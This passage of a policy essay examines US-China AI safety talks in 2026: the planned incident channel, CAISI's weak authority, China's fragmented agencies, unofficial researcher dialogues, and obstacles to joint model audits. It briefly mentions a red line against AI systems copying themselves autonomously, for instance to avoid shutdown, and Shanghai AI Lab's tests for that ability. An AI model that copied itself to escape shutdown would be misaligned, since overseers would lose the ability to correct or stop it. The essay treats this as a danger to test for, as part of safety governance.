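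The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had discussed the agenda, topics and participants several times. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as forthcoming. A delegation that included people from CAISI or Shanghai AI Lab would be a better sign for auditors than another general statement about safety.

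### Auditors and companies in the dialogue

The published terms of the September agreement give independent auditors no role. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes an exchange of views between the two countries and a channel for incidents, but doesn't mention evaluators or companies. Governments could bring them in later, since officials often consult outside experts, but neither METR nor Concordia AI can cite the agreement as permission to work together.

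The incident channel would be hard to run without companies. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutions or new regulators could run the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

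Auditors who have read many test logs could help officials set that threshold before an incident occurs. They could also find out afterwards whether a company reported everything it knew, but only if a government or the company gave them access.

Pre-release testing is a more direct opportunity for auditors. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on such duties, someone would have to check whether companies had met them, and auditors could do that. Exchanging good practice alone would not create a need for these checks.

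### The gap between expertise and authority

In its June 2026 analysis, published before the September talks, Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who know most about testing advanced models often don't have the power to act on the results, and that this power lies with people who lack the means to test. In each country, different agencies handle the tasks a government needs to perform: evaluating models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and obtaining decisions from leaders.

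CAISI has the deepest testing expertise in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these arrangements are voluntary. CAISI can tell the government that a model is dangerous but can't stop the company from releasing it.

CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Agencies that evaluate AI need to hire people who understand the leading models, and most of those people have worked at the companies that build them. A Chinese institute that had spent months arranging a joint test with Burns would have had to start again with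 his successor.

Officials reportedly paused CAISI's publications in June, but the pause was either partial or brief, since CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so these publications don't show whether CAISI could publish an unwelcome result about an American model.

The executive order behind the pause gives security agencies a larger role in testing. They lead a classified process, coordinated with CAISI, to measure a model's hacking ability and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The government keeps the benchmark secret because a published threshold might reveal what American hackers and defenders can do.

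This limits the exchange that Bessent described. American officials could explain how they schedule a pre-release test or protect a company's secrets, but they could not show their Chinese counterparts the test itself. METR or another private evaluator might have more to contribute than the officials, because its methods for testing published models are not classified.

The Department of Energy has both security authority and testing experience, at least in the nuclear field. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. The agency and Anthropic also built software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Secret testing can therefore lead to a safeguard that others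 may use. Sharing the method with a Chinese developer would require a separate decision, because a detailed description might also help someone avoid detection.

Bessent's Treasury Department leads the American side of the dialogue but does not usually handle AI policy, and Asia Society doubts that his small staff can easily coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which Bessent publicly faulted in November for failing to blacklist a company suspected of chip smuggling (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The officials who conduct the talks and those who know how to test therefore answer to cabinet members who have recently quarrelled.

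China divides the work among even more bodies. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments. But much of its work concerns online information, and its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans data centres and investment. The police, the intelligence service and the armed forces each have an interest in hacking. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but can't direct any of these bodies.

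He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, has a similar problem. He oversees finance and trade talks, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology policy, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration. So He Lifeng can make promises about trade more easily than about model testing.

Suppose Bessent and He agreed that neither country would allow the release of a model before someone had tested whether it could help make a biological weapon. CAISI could run the test in the United States, but it could not force developers to take part. China's Cyberspace Administration could withhold approval from a public AI service, but a company that only published its model's weights might not need that approval. The agency would also need Shanghai AI Lab or another specialist to run the test, and Asia Society finds no Chinese equivalent of CAISI's close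 work inside the laboratories.

Some later changes address part of the problem. China's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* has given evaluators a fuller official list of risks, and the September agreement gave the dialogue clear leaders and a timetable. Neither gave a testing body power over releases. Asia Society suggests that the dialogue itself could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few stronger members of CnAISDA. It considers the inclusion of Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a sign to watch for.

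The gap may matter less than Asia Society believes. When American and Soviet leaders wanted to compare ways of measuring nuclear tests, they sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva and had joint measurements within a year or so. Governments that want an agreement can lend their experts to the negotiators. Asia Society grants that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and its more modest claim is persuasive: two presidents may agree quickly, but their officials need testers to turn the agreement into a measurement.

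### Whether research contact grew

Chinese and Western researchers have met outside government since before the Geneva talks. In the China Focus essay, Li argues that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" while official cooperation collapsed. Li says this is because private foundations pay for much of the research cooperation, universities and non-profits can organize it without a treaty, and the researchers share an interest in understanding the risks. By contrast, US–China climate cooperation depended on political leaders and shrank when Trump first took office.

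| Unofficial contact | Record | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 12 rounds since October 2019 | A glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five sessions since October 2023 | Joint statements, including five "red lines" for AI |
| Singapore Consensus | 88 signatories from 11 countries in 2025; a new edition in 2026 | A shared list of research priorities |
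| International AI Safety Report | Chinese and Western contributors | A review of existing evidence |

The evidence that these dialogues survived Trump's return is stronger than the evidence that they grew. The International Dialogues held three of their five sessions between October 2023 and the end of 2024, while Biden was president, at Ditchley Park in England, in Beijing and in Venice. The later two were in Shanghai and London. A drop from three to two means little with so few meetings, but it isn't an increase. Li's sources for the 12 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue date from 2024, so they can't show that it became more active after Trump returned. Its participants did update their glossary in January 2026.

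Other contacts are new, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus and a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University, where researchers from the American Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for advanced AI. Li reasonably argues that researchers found new places to meet while the governments were barely talking. But a list of successful meetings leaves out those that organizers cancelled or never proposed. Li has also worked for several institutes in this field, including one at Fudan.

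Co-authorship would give a better measure. Researchers could compare, before and after January 2025, the share of AI safety papers that have at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution. Li provides no such figures. They would need careful interpretation, because the Singapore Consensus would count as one paper despite its 88 signatories, and a paper on governance would count as much as a paper on testing. A visiting Chinese student who listed both a Beijing and a California university could also make an ordinary American project look international.

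The contrast Li drew has since weakened. Li noted that no official AI framework had followed the trade truce of October 2025 and that none might follow under Trump, but the two governments agreed on one in 2026.

### Joint statements and joint tests

The results in the table are mostly definitions, warnings, research priorities and reviews. None came from American and Chinese teams running the same test on a model. Carnegie and Concordia AI have also written together, but about international assessments of AI risk and about AI safety as a global public good. The clearest cases of hands-on testing across the US-China divide involve third countries or published materials, such as BAAI's red-teaming with Singapore and the international network's use of test questions from Tsinghua.

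Joint statements can still give evaluators a starting point for tests. In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues agreed that AI systems should not copy themselves autonomously. Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for that ability, so evaluators elsewhere could focus first on a danger that respected scientists in both countries already recognize. They would still have to decide what counts as copying. A model that copies itself at a user's request is different from one that does so to avoid being shut down, and the one-line agreement doesn't specify which case it forbids.

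The glossary could help in a similar way. Li thinks its definitions of "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" are more precise than either government's, but knows of no mechanism for adding them to official American standards. Li proposes liaisons between the dialogue's participants and standards bodies in both countries, regular briefings for policymakers, and moving more researchers into government. Jade Leung, for example, moved from an Oxford research centre to OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute. In Washington, however, the same experience can count against a candidate, as Burns's four days at CAISI show.

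Officials have so far made little use of these contacts. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

Private funding protects joint statements from political trouble better than it would protect joint tests. Scientists can sign a warning after a weekend in Venice without exchanging code, but evaluators who want to share private questions or examine a closed model need lawyers, export classifications and the developer's consent. A government can interfere at each of these points. A foundation can pay METR's costs, but it can't overrule an order like the one that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models in June. The survival of the dialogues is therefore only weak evidence that joint audits would survive.

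### How fragile the arrangement is

The renewed official talks have continued despite some serious disputes. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Less than two weeks later, Bessent and He were discussing incident notification. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi received Trump warmly three days later, and AI safety remained on their agenda.

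Those disputes tested the leaders' willingness to talk. A joint audit would require much more of both governments than talking does. Bessent praised the military agreement in the same interview in which he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories must stay ahead. The agencies that conduct the diplomacy also helped write the November chip rule. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the Americans would use technical information they shared to design the next restriction, and the distillation accusations give American officials reason to worry about how China would use what they shared.

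Holding the dialogue within the trade consultations gives AI regular meetings and the attention of senior officials with direct access to their presidents, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs, minerals and chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If negotiators don't renew it, either side might cancel a meeting on test methods in protest at something else. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested in May that the governments discuss chip exports separately, which would remove at least one cause of trouble.

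Much also depends on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble as long as both men stayed in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress earlier that month, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought this left Trump less room to deliver on his promises. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Both can be right, since Trump may want the same thing as before but find it harder to get.

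Trump's term ends in January 2029. Two teams could test a published model and release their results well before then. But an AAL-3 audit takes several years, so even one that began in early 2027 could still be under way when the next president takes office. That is a risk because the last change of president ended the only official AI channel between the United States and China.
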